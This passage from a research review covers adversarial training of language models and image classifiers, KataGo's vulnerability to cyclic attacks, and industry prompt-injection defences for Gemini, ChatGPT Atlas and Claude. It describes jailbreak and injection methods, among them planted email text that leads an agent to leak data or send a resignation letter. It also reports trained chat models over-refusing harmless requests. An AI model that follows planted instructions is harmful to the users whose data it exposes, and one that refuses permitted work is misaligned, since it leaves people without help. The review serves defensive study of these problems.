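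In the comparison on Llama 2, the combined method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer processor hours, so counting passes exaggerates the practical saving.

### Giving harder examples more weight

CAT averages the loss over all attacked requests, so a few that still succeed can get lost among many that the model already refuses. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) address this with WARDEN, in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. In place of the average loss over attacked requests, it minimises

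τ · log(average of exp(L/τ))

plus a small term that controls τ. Each example then influences training in proportion to exp(L/τ), where L is its loss. Suppose that three requests in a batch have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3. In an ordinary average the fourth gets 25% of the weight. With τ = 1 it gets 71%, and with τ = 10 it gets 29%.

WARDEN can learn τ gradually or recompute it for every batch. It works with any of the earlier attacks, including MixAT, a 2025 method that trains on attacks in both embeddings and text. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B under GCG, which was the strongest of the four attacks tested or tied for strongest.

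| Training | GCG success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 10.0% | 100% | 64.9% |
| CAT, published model | 2.5% | 85% | 63.5% |
| CAT, retrained | 22.5% | 100% | 64.2% |
| CAT with WARDEN, τ learned | 0.0% | 65% | 63.6% |
| CAT with WARDEN, τ recomputed | 17.5% | 100% | 64.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 90% | 63.5% |
| MixAT with WARDEN | 5.0% | 100% | 63.5% |

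Among the CAT models, those that resisted GCG best also refused the most harmless requests. The version with no successful attacks refused 14 of 40 simple requests. MixAT with WARDEN was an exception, with two successful attacks in 40 and no harmless requests refused. MMLU scores, which are based on exam questions, barely reflect excessive refusals, so they are a poor measure of whether a chat model is still useful.

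The original Mistral-7B was much weaker. GCG succeeded against it 87.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% after CAT and 17.5% after CAT with WARDEN. The share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 95% with WARDEN. None of the tested attacks succeeded against Zephyr trained using MixAT with WARDEN, and the model answered every harmless request.

These results look like real progress since 2024, but the evidence that WARDEN is responsible is weaker. The two CAT models in the table nominally use the same method, yet they differ by 20 points under GCG, which is more than most of the gains from WARDEN. The weighting is also sensitive to how τ is set. In one CAPO experiment on Mistral, the average attack success rate was 44.1% without WARDEN, 53.6% with WARDEN when τ's adjustable part was held fixed, and about 20.6% when that part was recomputed.

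### Why moving embeddings might protect against words

Fu and Wang (2026) offer the first theory of why CAT works, in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In their simplified version, the prompt contains N points, each with a numerical label that follows a hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict the label of one more point. The model is a single-layer linear transformer, whose attention is simpler than that of real language models. An embedding matrix converts each point before the model processes it.

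During training, the attacker moves each embedded point by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead moves the last M points in the prompt by up to ρ each, before the embedding. Fu and Wang prove that

error under attack ≤ C · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C′

where C and C′ are constants. The σ values are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions. A larger ε in training makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller.

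In this setting, moving a point by ρ moves its embedding by at most ρ times the largest singular value. Training against all embedding changes of size up to ε therefore also covers sufficiently small changes to the original points.

If every singular value is 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term of the bound, and raising it to 2 cuts the term to a seventeenth of its original value. The constant C′ remains however large ε becomes. The bound is also loose. When ρ = 0 there is no attack, so the bound applies to ordinary error, and it still falls as ε grows, even though training with ε = 0 already gives the lowest possible ordinary error in this model.

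Their formula for the trained model also points to a drawback, because a larger ε shrinks every prediction towards zero when the embedding matrix is held fixed. A model that always predicts zero can't be manipulated, but it is useless, much like a chat model that refuses every request.

The theory establishes very little about full-size chat models. The proof replaces the real training loss with a simpler one that is never smaller, and it assumes an attacker who is trying to get a wrong number rather than a harmful answer. More importantly, attacks in text make large changes to embeddings. If two tokens' embeddings have the same length and are roughly at right angles, replacing one with the other moves the embedding by about 1.4 times that length, which is 28 times the 5% limit that Xhonneux and colleagues used for Mistral. The theory doesn't explain why CAT protects against changes far larger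 than those it trains on.

Experiments on real models don't settle how ε affects robustness either. Xhonneux and colleagues write that a larger ε made Gemma more robust and less useful, but the numbers in their appendix show the opposite trend.

Fu and Wang also used the theory to design a new method, ER-CAT, which penalises differences between the singular values. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded 84.6% of the time before training, 12.6% after CAT and 16.4% after ER-CAT. They measured usefulness by how often a judge model preferred Vicuna's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. This win rate was 76.9% before training, 36.7% after CAT and 65.1% after ER-CAT.

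The experiments only weakly support the theory. ER-CAT appears to make a good trade, but it also gives the adversarial loss a fifth of the weight it has in CAT, which alone could preserve usefulness. Varying the strength of the new penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, ER-CAT's win rate was 29.7%, well below CAT's 45.7%.

### Do these models refuse whatever looks unusual?

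In CAT and latent adversarial training, every attacked request is harmful and should be refused, while every harmless request is left unaltered. A model could therefore do well on the training data by refusing anything odd, without judging whether it is harmful. A good score against attacks wouldn't reveal this. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), notes that even a defence that only ever gives safe but uninformative answers can count as robust.

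R2D2 did learn something of this kind, though its cue was phrasing rather than strangeness. The harmful requests in its training data are mostly commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered a politely worded question about building a bomb. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands, such as a request to explain photosynthesis.

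Earlier tests missed the problem because they used the model's chat format for the safety questions but not for the exam questions. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions in the chat format, the R2D2 model refused 308 and Zephyr with CAT refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none.

CAT's uneven protection also partly fits the objection. On Mistral, CAT stopped most of GCG's gibberish attacks but few of PAIR's normal-sounding requests. The same was true of Phi-3, which also refused a third of harmless commands.

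Zephyr trained with CAT is a clear counterexample. It resisted 90% of PAIR's fluent attacks and answered nearly all the harmless commands. Xhonneux and colleagues also tested harmful requests that they had reworded politely. These succeeded 52.5% of the time on the original Zephyr, 12.5% on the R2D2 model and 0% on the CAT model. The automatic judge missed some harmful answers, so the true rates may be higher. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and Llama-3 with latent training still answered 99.8% of the harmless requests.

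Over-refusal is therefore common with these methods but avoidable, and it depends heavily on the model and the training settings. None of these tests fully addresses the objection as stated, because their harmless requests are all in ordinary language. A direct test would add a GCG string to "Tell me a story" and check whether the model still tells one.

Refusals are also only part of the harm to a model's usefulness. In Fu and Wang's tests, CAT reduced Mistral's win rate from 91.0% to 15.8%, while PAIR's success rate fell from 56.0% to 12.2%. The win rate doesn't separate refusals from poor answers, but a drop that large would make the model a bad assistant either way. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell much less, from 91.1% to 77.1%, but BEAST still succeeded against it 21.2% of the time.

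## Attacks that the training did not include

A developer has to choose the attacks for adversarial training, but an attacker can use others. The language classifiers' protection mostly carried over from one search program to another, but not to attack text placed at the start of the input. With image classifiers, researchers can keep the attack method the same and change only ε.

### A larger ε than in training

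In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), Addepalli, Jain and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with four established methods, once at 8/255 and once at 16/255, and attacked every model at both budgets. The methods were plain PGD training; TRADES; AWP, which also perturbs the model's weights during training; and FAT, which stops each training attack soon after it starts to succeed. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and under GAMA, another gradient attack, at 16/255.

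| Method | Training ε | Clean | Attacked at 8/255 | Attacked at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| Plain PGD | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.3% | 22.9% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 15.9% |

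When the attacker's budget doubles to 16/255, the accuracy of models trained at 8/255 falls from just under 50% to between 15% and 20%. That is still better than an undefended model, whose accuracy is already zero at 8/255. Training at 16/255 helped the plain PGD and FAT models against the larger attack, but it made the TRADES and AWP models worse at both budgets and reduced the clean accuracy of all four.

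At 16/255, the labels copied from the original pictures are sometimes wrong. Addepalli and colleagues show a frog that starts to look like a deer under attack but keeps the label "frog", and they attribute the loss of clean accuracy to such mismatches.

An error on such a picture is partly excusable in a test too, so Addepalli and colleagues also used Square Attack at 16/255. Attacks like this, which don't follow a robust model's gradients, tend to leave the object recognisable. The models trained at 8/255 scored 25–29% under it. Training at 16/255 still moved the two methods in opposite directions, raising plain PGD training to 32% and lowering TRADES to 19%.

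Their own method softens the label for the largest training attacks, so the model learns to give an answer between its answers for the clean picture and for an even more heavily attacked version. On RobustBench, it scores 58.0% at 8/255, compared with 56.2% for AWP on the same architecture, with almost identical clean accuracy.

*Blind Adversarial Training* (Xie, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes another way a large ε can backfire. Suppose a frog picture and a toad picture differ by 20 colour steps in every value. At ε = 8/255, the boxes of permitted changes around them do not touch. At 16/255 the boxes overlap, and the model is trained to give both labels to any picture in the overlap. Xie and colleagues trained small networks at several budgets on four image datasets and attacked them at many other budgets. The models were weak against changes larger than those in training and "overly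 defensive" against smaller ones, where they were less accurate than they could have been.

Fast training methods do especially badly at large budgets. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, the clean accuracy of N-FGSM, one such method, fell from 87.4% with training at 4/255 to 61.2% at 16/255. Another, MultiGrad, collapsed at 16/255 and scored 0.0% under ten-step PGD.

### Which budget to train at

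Training at a smaller budget than the developer expects to face can work better than training at the expected budget. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) trained CIFAR-10 models at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 colour steps out of 255, then attacked all of them at 8. The model trained at 4 did best. Under a 200-iteration attack, it classified 60.3% of pictures correctly, compared with 53.6% for the model trained at 8. Both figures are averages over three training runs.

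Their unusual training method used a single attack step towards the most likely wrong class. It also altered the labels by spreading some of the correct class's probability over the other classes.

Later attacks cast doubt on this result. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested two of Wang and Zhang's models, whose names suggest that both were trained at 4/255. Their reported accuracies of 58.6% and 66.9% fell to 29.4% and 26.9%, well below the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' model. The second model still classified 69.6% of pictures correctly under PGD with the usual loss, but only 29.7% under PGD with the ratio-based loss, so the usual loss was evidently very poor for attacking this model. Croce and Hein did not retest the versions trained at 8/255, so it is unknown whether the ranking of the two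 budgets would hold under a better attack.

Better-tested results support training at or slightly above the expected attack budget. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports robust accuracy of 50.8%, 51.7% and 51.8% for plain adversarial training at 8/255, 8.8/255 and 9.6/255 respectively, tested with a strong combination of attacks at 8/255. With extra training images the gain shrank to 0.4 points, and TRADES did not benefit in the same way. Addepalli and colleagues trained their PGD model at 16/255, which is above the best training budget for a test at 8/255.

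*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) works out the best training budget for classifiers simple enough to analyse exactly. This budget generally differs from the attacker's by an amount that depends partly on the norm.

Any single ε is also a compromise between pictures. A picture close to another class can be robust only within a small ε, while one far from the boundary could withstand a much larger one. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) therefore gives each training picture its own budget. The average was around 11/255, with some pictures well above 8/255 and others below it. *MMA Training* (2018) also adapts the budget, on the grounds that training at a fixed ε may not widen the margin of a picture whose margin is smaller than ε. The MMA model on RobustBench scores 41.4% at 8/255, less than plain PGD training. However,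 its network is smaller, and its developers wanted a good balance across budgets, which a test at one budget can't measure.

### Other norms

An ℓ2 budget limits the overall size of a change instead of the change to each colour value. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An attacker could reach the same length by moving only 192 values by 32/255 each, but training within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 never includes changes that large to single values.

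Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, attacked a RobustBench model trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. They used an ℓ2 budget of √d × 8/255, where d is the number of pixels, and the model's accuracy fell below 5%. They call these changes imperceptible and only slightly different from those in training. "Slightly" understates the difference, because the budget is about 1.0 if d counts pixels and 1.74 if it counts colour values, while RobustBench's own ℓ2 test uses 0.5. The result still shows that the ℓ∞ score is a poor guide to accuracy under larger changes of another shape.

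Researchers compared adversarial training with one of the simplest classifiers, which gives each picture the label of the most similar training picture. Suppose the nearest training picture of the correct class is at distance D, and the nearest of any other class is at distance D + g. After a change shorter than g/2, the first is still less than D + g/2 away and every training picture of another class is more than D + g/2 away, so the label stays correct. This guarantee does not depend on any attack, because the classifier never trained on one.

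On 135 two-class problems, such as dogs against frogs, this nearest-neighbour classifier had higher average accuracy under varied attacks than TRADES. It also beat almost all of 69 RobustBench models when the attacks differed from those used in training. It is a strong baseline, but hardly anyone would use it in a product, because classifiers that compare raw colour values are poor at recognising objects in new photographs.

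In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) trained small MNIST networks on PGD attacks under one norm at a time and tested them under three norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

| Norm in training | Clean | PGD, ℓ1 | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.1% | 95.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| ℓ1 | 98.5% | 96.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
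| ℓ2 | 98.3% | 96.8% | 63.5% | 2.2% |
| ℓ∞ | 84.4% | 44.0% | 10.0% | 59.2% |

Training against ℓ2 attacks gave almost no protection against ℓ∞ attacks. Training against ℓ∞ attacks left the network much more vulnerable to the ℓ1 attack than an undefended network, although this attack was otherwise too weak to do much harm.

Protection carried over better on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 70.0% under an ℓ2 PGD attack and 57.7% under the ℓ2 version of AutoAttack. The size of Hagai and Weiss's ℓ2 budget probably explains much of the apparent contradiction with their result. Whether protection carries over from one norm to another depends on the dataset and the sizes of the two budgets.

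The attack's loss function matters even within one norm. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on ℓ2 PGD and tracked its accuracy under that attack and under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also limits the perturbation's ℓ2 length but uses a different loss. At times, accuracy rose under PGD while it fell under Carlini–Wagner.

### Training on several attacks at once

A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect can train on several. The simplest method is to minimise the average loss over them. Ibrahim and colleagues treat each attack as a separate domain, as in the domain account, and ask how to train on some domains so that the model also withstands attacks it wasn't trained on.

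One way to check that different attacks produce different kinds of picture is to train a network to identify which attack was used. On attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, such a network was right 45.1% of the time with nine options, compared with 11% for guessing. It could tell some attacks apart even when they shared a norm and an ε.

Their defence takes a method called REx from research on ordinary changes of domain. It adds a penalty for uneven losses:

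average loss over the attacks + β · variance of the losses

Suppose one setting of the weights has losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0 on three attacks, and another has a loss of 1.1 on each. The first has the lower average, 1.0 against 1.1, but its variance is 0.5, while the second's is 0. With β = 1, adding the variance to the average gives 1.5 and 1.1, so the second is better under REx. This suits a defence because an attacker will use whichever attack works best.

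The table compares ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. The models in the last two columns were trained on clean pictures and three attacks: ℓ∞ PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. None of the models were trained on AutoAttack, colour shifts or warps, which bend the picture slightly.

| Test | Trained on ℓ∞ PGD only | Average of several attacks | Average with REx |
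|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.8% | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 47.3% | 34.4% | 48.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.4% | 14.5% | 29.6% |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | 44.8% | 33.5% | 43.1% |
| Colour shifts | 50.5% | 24.5% | 63.5% |
| Warps | 12.1% | 4.0% | 31.8% |
| Worst of the norm-limited attacks | 16.9% | 14.2% | 23.5% |

Simply adding attacks to the training made the model less robust than training on PGD alone. With REx, accuracy rose on both attacks that were not bounded by a norm, although the training had included nothing like them, but clean accuracy fell by about four points. Adversarial training can therefore protect against new attacks, depending on how the developer combines the training attacks.

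The bottom row leaves out a harder setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which Ibrahim and colleagues consider too strong to be informative, although an attacker would have no reason to avoid it. The REx model scored 5.3% on this setting and the PGD model scored 2.5%.

Warping and colour-shifting are only two of many ways to alter a picture without changing its subject. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change many of its colour values by far more than 8/255, which puts the result outside the limit set by any ordinary ε. In *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (2018), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues fooled image classifiers only by rotating and shifting the pictures.

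### New opponents for a Go program

The board game Go has no ε, since an attacker may play any legal move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, still regard Go as an easy case for a defence, because the best programs play far better than people, each turn offers a limited number of moves, and a program need not lose ordinary playing strength to become robust.

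KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, already had a known weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the "cyclic" attack, which leads KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures it. The attack works because KataGo misjudges how safe such rings are. The attacking program loses to amateurs, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo. One of the attacking program's developers learned the technique and beat several top programs without a computer's help.

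KataGo looks ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much. It is already superhuman at about 64 visits. An attacker in these experiments learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started some of its practice games from cyclic positions, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then continued training that attacker against the defended KataGo, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This took 8% as much compute as the defence, and the attacker's strategy barely changed.

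They also built their own defence by training KataGo and an attacker in turn over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself until its win rate levelled off. The attacker then trained against the new KataGo. The table shows how both defended versions did against attackers they had not trained against.

| KataGo's training | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
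|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| Cyclic positions, to December 2023 | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, to May 2024 | Another retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
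| Nine rounds | Newly trained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The gift attacker found a new weakness. It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stops KataGo from recapturing. Every other attacker in the table still used rings, with small differences in their size and in the stones inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle each variant it trained against, and beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, but it did not learn what the variants have in common.

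The domain account applies here too, although Go involves no pictures or norms. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different architecture, a vision transformer, and it lost 78% of games to a cyclic attacker at 65,536 visits. They suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent that tries to form rings.

### Defences that only looked strong

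The Go attackers had to learn to beat each new defence. Many defences for image classifiers failed as soon as somebody tested them properly.

One common problem is gradient masking. Suppose a classifier gives "frog" a score of 1 and "toad" a score of 0. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the classifier's answer for any picture, but it brings the probability of "frog" so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss is then exactly zero, so PGD doesn't move from its starting point and the model appears to withstand the attack.

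Croce and Hein found that PGD with the usual loss greatly overestimated the robustness of a published CIFAR-10 model. The model's accuracy was 81.3% on clean images, 79.7% under this attack and 40.2% under AutoAttack. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant was enough to make plain PGD far more effective. In this case, the developers had tested the model with a stronger attack than plain PGD and had reported 43.2%.

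In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. Some defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding, which an attacker can replace with a smooth approximation. Others added randomness, which an attacker can counter by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Others passed the input through so many computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

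PGD training survived the review. It adds no component that blocks or scrambles the gradient, and the finished model is an ordinary network. In principle, a model could learn during training to produce misleading gradients, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. But PGD with a random start computes the gradient at many points, and making the gradient misleading at all of them is much harder.

A tester can look for hidden gradients by comparing attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't. The gradient attacks ought to reduce accuracy more. On the model of Mądry and colleagues they do, reducing it to about 44%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduces it only to 53%. Square Attack was the stronger one against a defence based on an unusual, discontinuous activation function, leaving 20.4% accuracy where the best gradient attack in AutoAttack left 32.3%. The defence's developers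 had reported 52.4%, and RobustBench now lists it at 7.4%.

Of the 49 non-random models that Croce and Hein retested, 13 lost more than 10 points of their reported accuracy and 8 lost more than 30. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. One defence changed how classes are arranged in the network's hidden layers, another penalised the gradients, and a third replaced the usual training loss. Croce and Hein tested the third with and without adversarial training.

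| Defence | Clean | Robust, as reported | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged hidden layers | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| Penalty on gradients | 93.8% | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| New loss alone | 93.5% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| New loss with adversarial training | 80.9% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |

The two versions of the new loss used networks of different depth, but that can't explain a gap of 43 points, so adversarial training evidently supplied nearly all of the robustness. RobustBench lists other defences that failed, including ClusTR, a clustering-based method with 91.03% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy. ClusTR ranks just above the undefended model, which is more accurate on clean pictures.

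High clean accuracy combined with a high robust score was a warning sign in these years. Adversarial training usually lowered clean accuracy, and most of the defences that failed had kept it above 89%.

Models with real adversarial training can also look more robust than they are, though the gap is usually smaller. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one fast method had 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* mentions a large model trained with MART whose accuracy fell from 71.1% under 20-step PGD to 60.6% under stronger attacks.

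Language-model defences have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that overcame twelve of them, including some that used adversarial training.

### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence that attackers can break may still be worth having if breaking it takes enough effort. Tseng and colleagues say this about their own defences, all of which increased the compute needed for a successful attack.

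Adversarial training increased the computing needed to beat KataGo most when KataGo searched deeply. The original attacker learned to beat the undefended network at low visits and soon won at 4,096 visits as well. Against the network that had nine rounds of adversarial training, a new attacker stalled at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits after about 1,400 GPU-days. There was no such increase at 256 visits, where the new attacker won over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network.

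The percentages of compute also make the attacks seem less demanding than they were. The attacker from the final round used 26% as much compute as the KataGo version it faced, but KataGo's total includes the training that first taught it to play Go. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. However, a Go attacker needs to be trained only once and can then win game after game, and a human expert could carry out several of the attacks without a computer.

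Hidden gradients create extra work only for the first person to develop a better attack. Anyone can now download AutoAttack and run it with its standard settings, so that extra work doesn't justify a defence if AutoAttack reduces the model's accuracy to zero.

An attacker who uses a larger ε than the training did makes changes that are easier to see. The models that Addepalli and colleagues trained at 8/255 fail on most pictures at 16/255, but a person may notice changes that large, whereas half a colour step is enough against an undefended model. This difference matters only if a person looks at the pictures.

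Adversarial training can also make successful changes rarer without eliminating them. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) reports that this happens in ResNet-18 models even at budgets much larger than the one used in training, where accuracy is close to zero with or without adversarial training. An attacker who tries changes at random would need more attempts against such a model, but one who can follow the gradient would succeed almost as easily as against an undefended one.

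## Adversarial training in deployed systems

Companies now sell chat models as agents that read email, browse the web and run code for their users. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a new email that contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all train their models on such attacks. Outsiders have only black-box access to these models, so an attacker's budget is usually the number of queries or attempts they can make.

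### Gemini before and after training

The most detailed comparison is from Google DeepMind. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences against injection, and then Gemini 2.5, which had been trained on such attacks.

The attacker plants text in an email or a calendar entry to make Gemini send out private data. The attacker doesn't know the data or the user's earlier conversation, so one planted text has to work in many conversations. A program repeatedly improves the text, testing each version on 25 to 50 invented conversations at a time. The attack success rate is the share of new conversations in which the best version works.

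All three attack programs adapt to the model they attack. In TAP, a language model rewrites the text and keeps the versions that bring Gemini's output closest to the desired action. Actor-Critic uses one model to write the text and another to suggest improvements, guided by Gemini's output probabilities. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that make the attack more likely to succeed.

To train Gemini 2.5, the team gave successful attacks to a language model, which wrote thousands more like them. To get examples of good behaviour, they added a warning to the prompt and collected replies in which Gemini ignored the planted text and did what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini to reply that way, and also used reinforcement learning. The training included attacks that exploited the email function but none that exploited the calendar.

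| Attack | Gemini 2.0, success | Gemini 2.5, success | Queries, 2.0 | Queries, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 2,700 | 2,160 |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 540 | 1,560 |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 12,519 | 12,519 |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 4,320 | 2,160 |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 16,740 | 12,480 |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 125,188 | None succeeded |

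On average, the attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points. The training protected much better against random tokens than against fluent text, as it did for some of the chat models trained on embedding attacks. TAP remained almost as effective as before on the calendar function, which the training had left out. But Actor-Critic lost more effectiveness there than on email, so the omission can't fully explain TAP's result.

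Adversarial training made the attacks work less often, but there is little sign that it made them much more expensive to build. Attacks that still worked usually took no more queries than before. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful attack text against Gemini 2.0 at under $10.

Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model than 2.0, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Shi and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also follow planted instructions better. They suspect this limited the improvement against fluent attacks. Results for a version of Gemini 2.5 without adversarial training would show how much the training helped, but the report does not include any.

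The team also tried old attacks, built against Gemini 2.0, on 1,799 prompts. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The team points out that this test alone would have made the new model seem much more robust than it is.

Against TAP, the most successful attack in the table, a warning in the prompt helped more than adversarial training did. On the calendar task, TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.5 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it. Against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, it succeeded 10.8% of the time. But the warning tells the model not to reveal private information, which would hinder a user who wants the agent to send some. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning is well suited to their simple test and would be less effective against attacks that take several steps.

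### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar effort for the agent in the company's web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker writes a text, a simulator returns the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response, and the attacker revises the text and tries again. In one successful attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an email planted in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

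OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that worked and gave the new version to all Atlas users. The post doesn't include attack success rates from before or after the training, so it is evidence that OpenAI uses adversarial training but not of how well it works. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

In *GPT-Red*, published in July 2026, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained an attacker and a varied group of defending models at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. The training used about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6.

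One of the attacks plants text that imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 is the closest to an undefended model in the comparison, but it had already received other robustness training, and the two models differ in many other ways.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for a 2025 competition, though nobody had adapted those attacks to it. When GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks in the same scenarios, slightly under 4% of its attempts succeeded.

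The hardest tests used attacks and tasks that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of GPT-5.6's training. They trained the model on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and they left attacks on coding agents out of training entirely. GPT-5.6 failed against 11% to just under 50% of the attacks in these tests, though some of the failures may be grading errors. Even so, these results are far worse than the most favourable figure in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), which is a failure rate of 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct injections, where the attacker writes to the model as its user.

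OpenAI continued this training for its next model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. These are GPT-Red's tests, and the training used the same approach, so the test attacks probably resemble those in training. An outside company, Gray Swan, tested the model on 1,810 attacks from its competitions. Within 15 attempts, Astra failed 8.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0%. That test ran with safeguards switched on, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training either.

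Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI found that this training made its models noticeably less useful, although adversarial training often has that effect on image classifiers and small chat models. One likely reason is that a prompt with injected text still contains a legitimate task, so the model learns to finish that task and ignore the injected text. The small chat models learned to refuse every attacked request instead.

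### Claude and its filters

In November 2025 Anthropic described how it trains Claude for browser use. It plants prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. For testing, the company uses an adaptive attacker that combines known techniques and gets 100 attempts in each environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With new safeguards |
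|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

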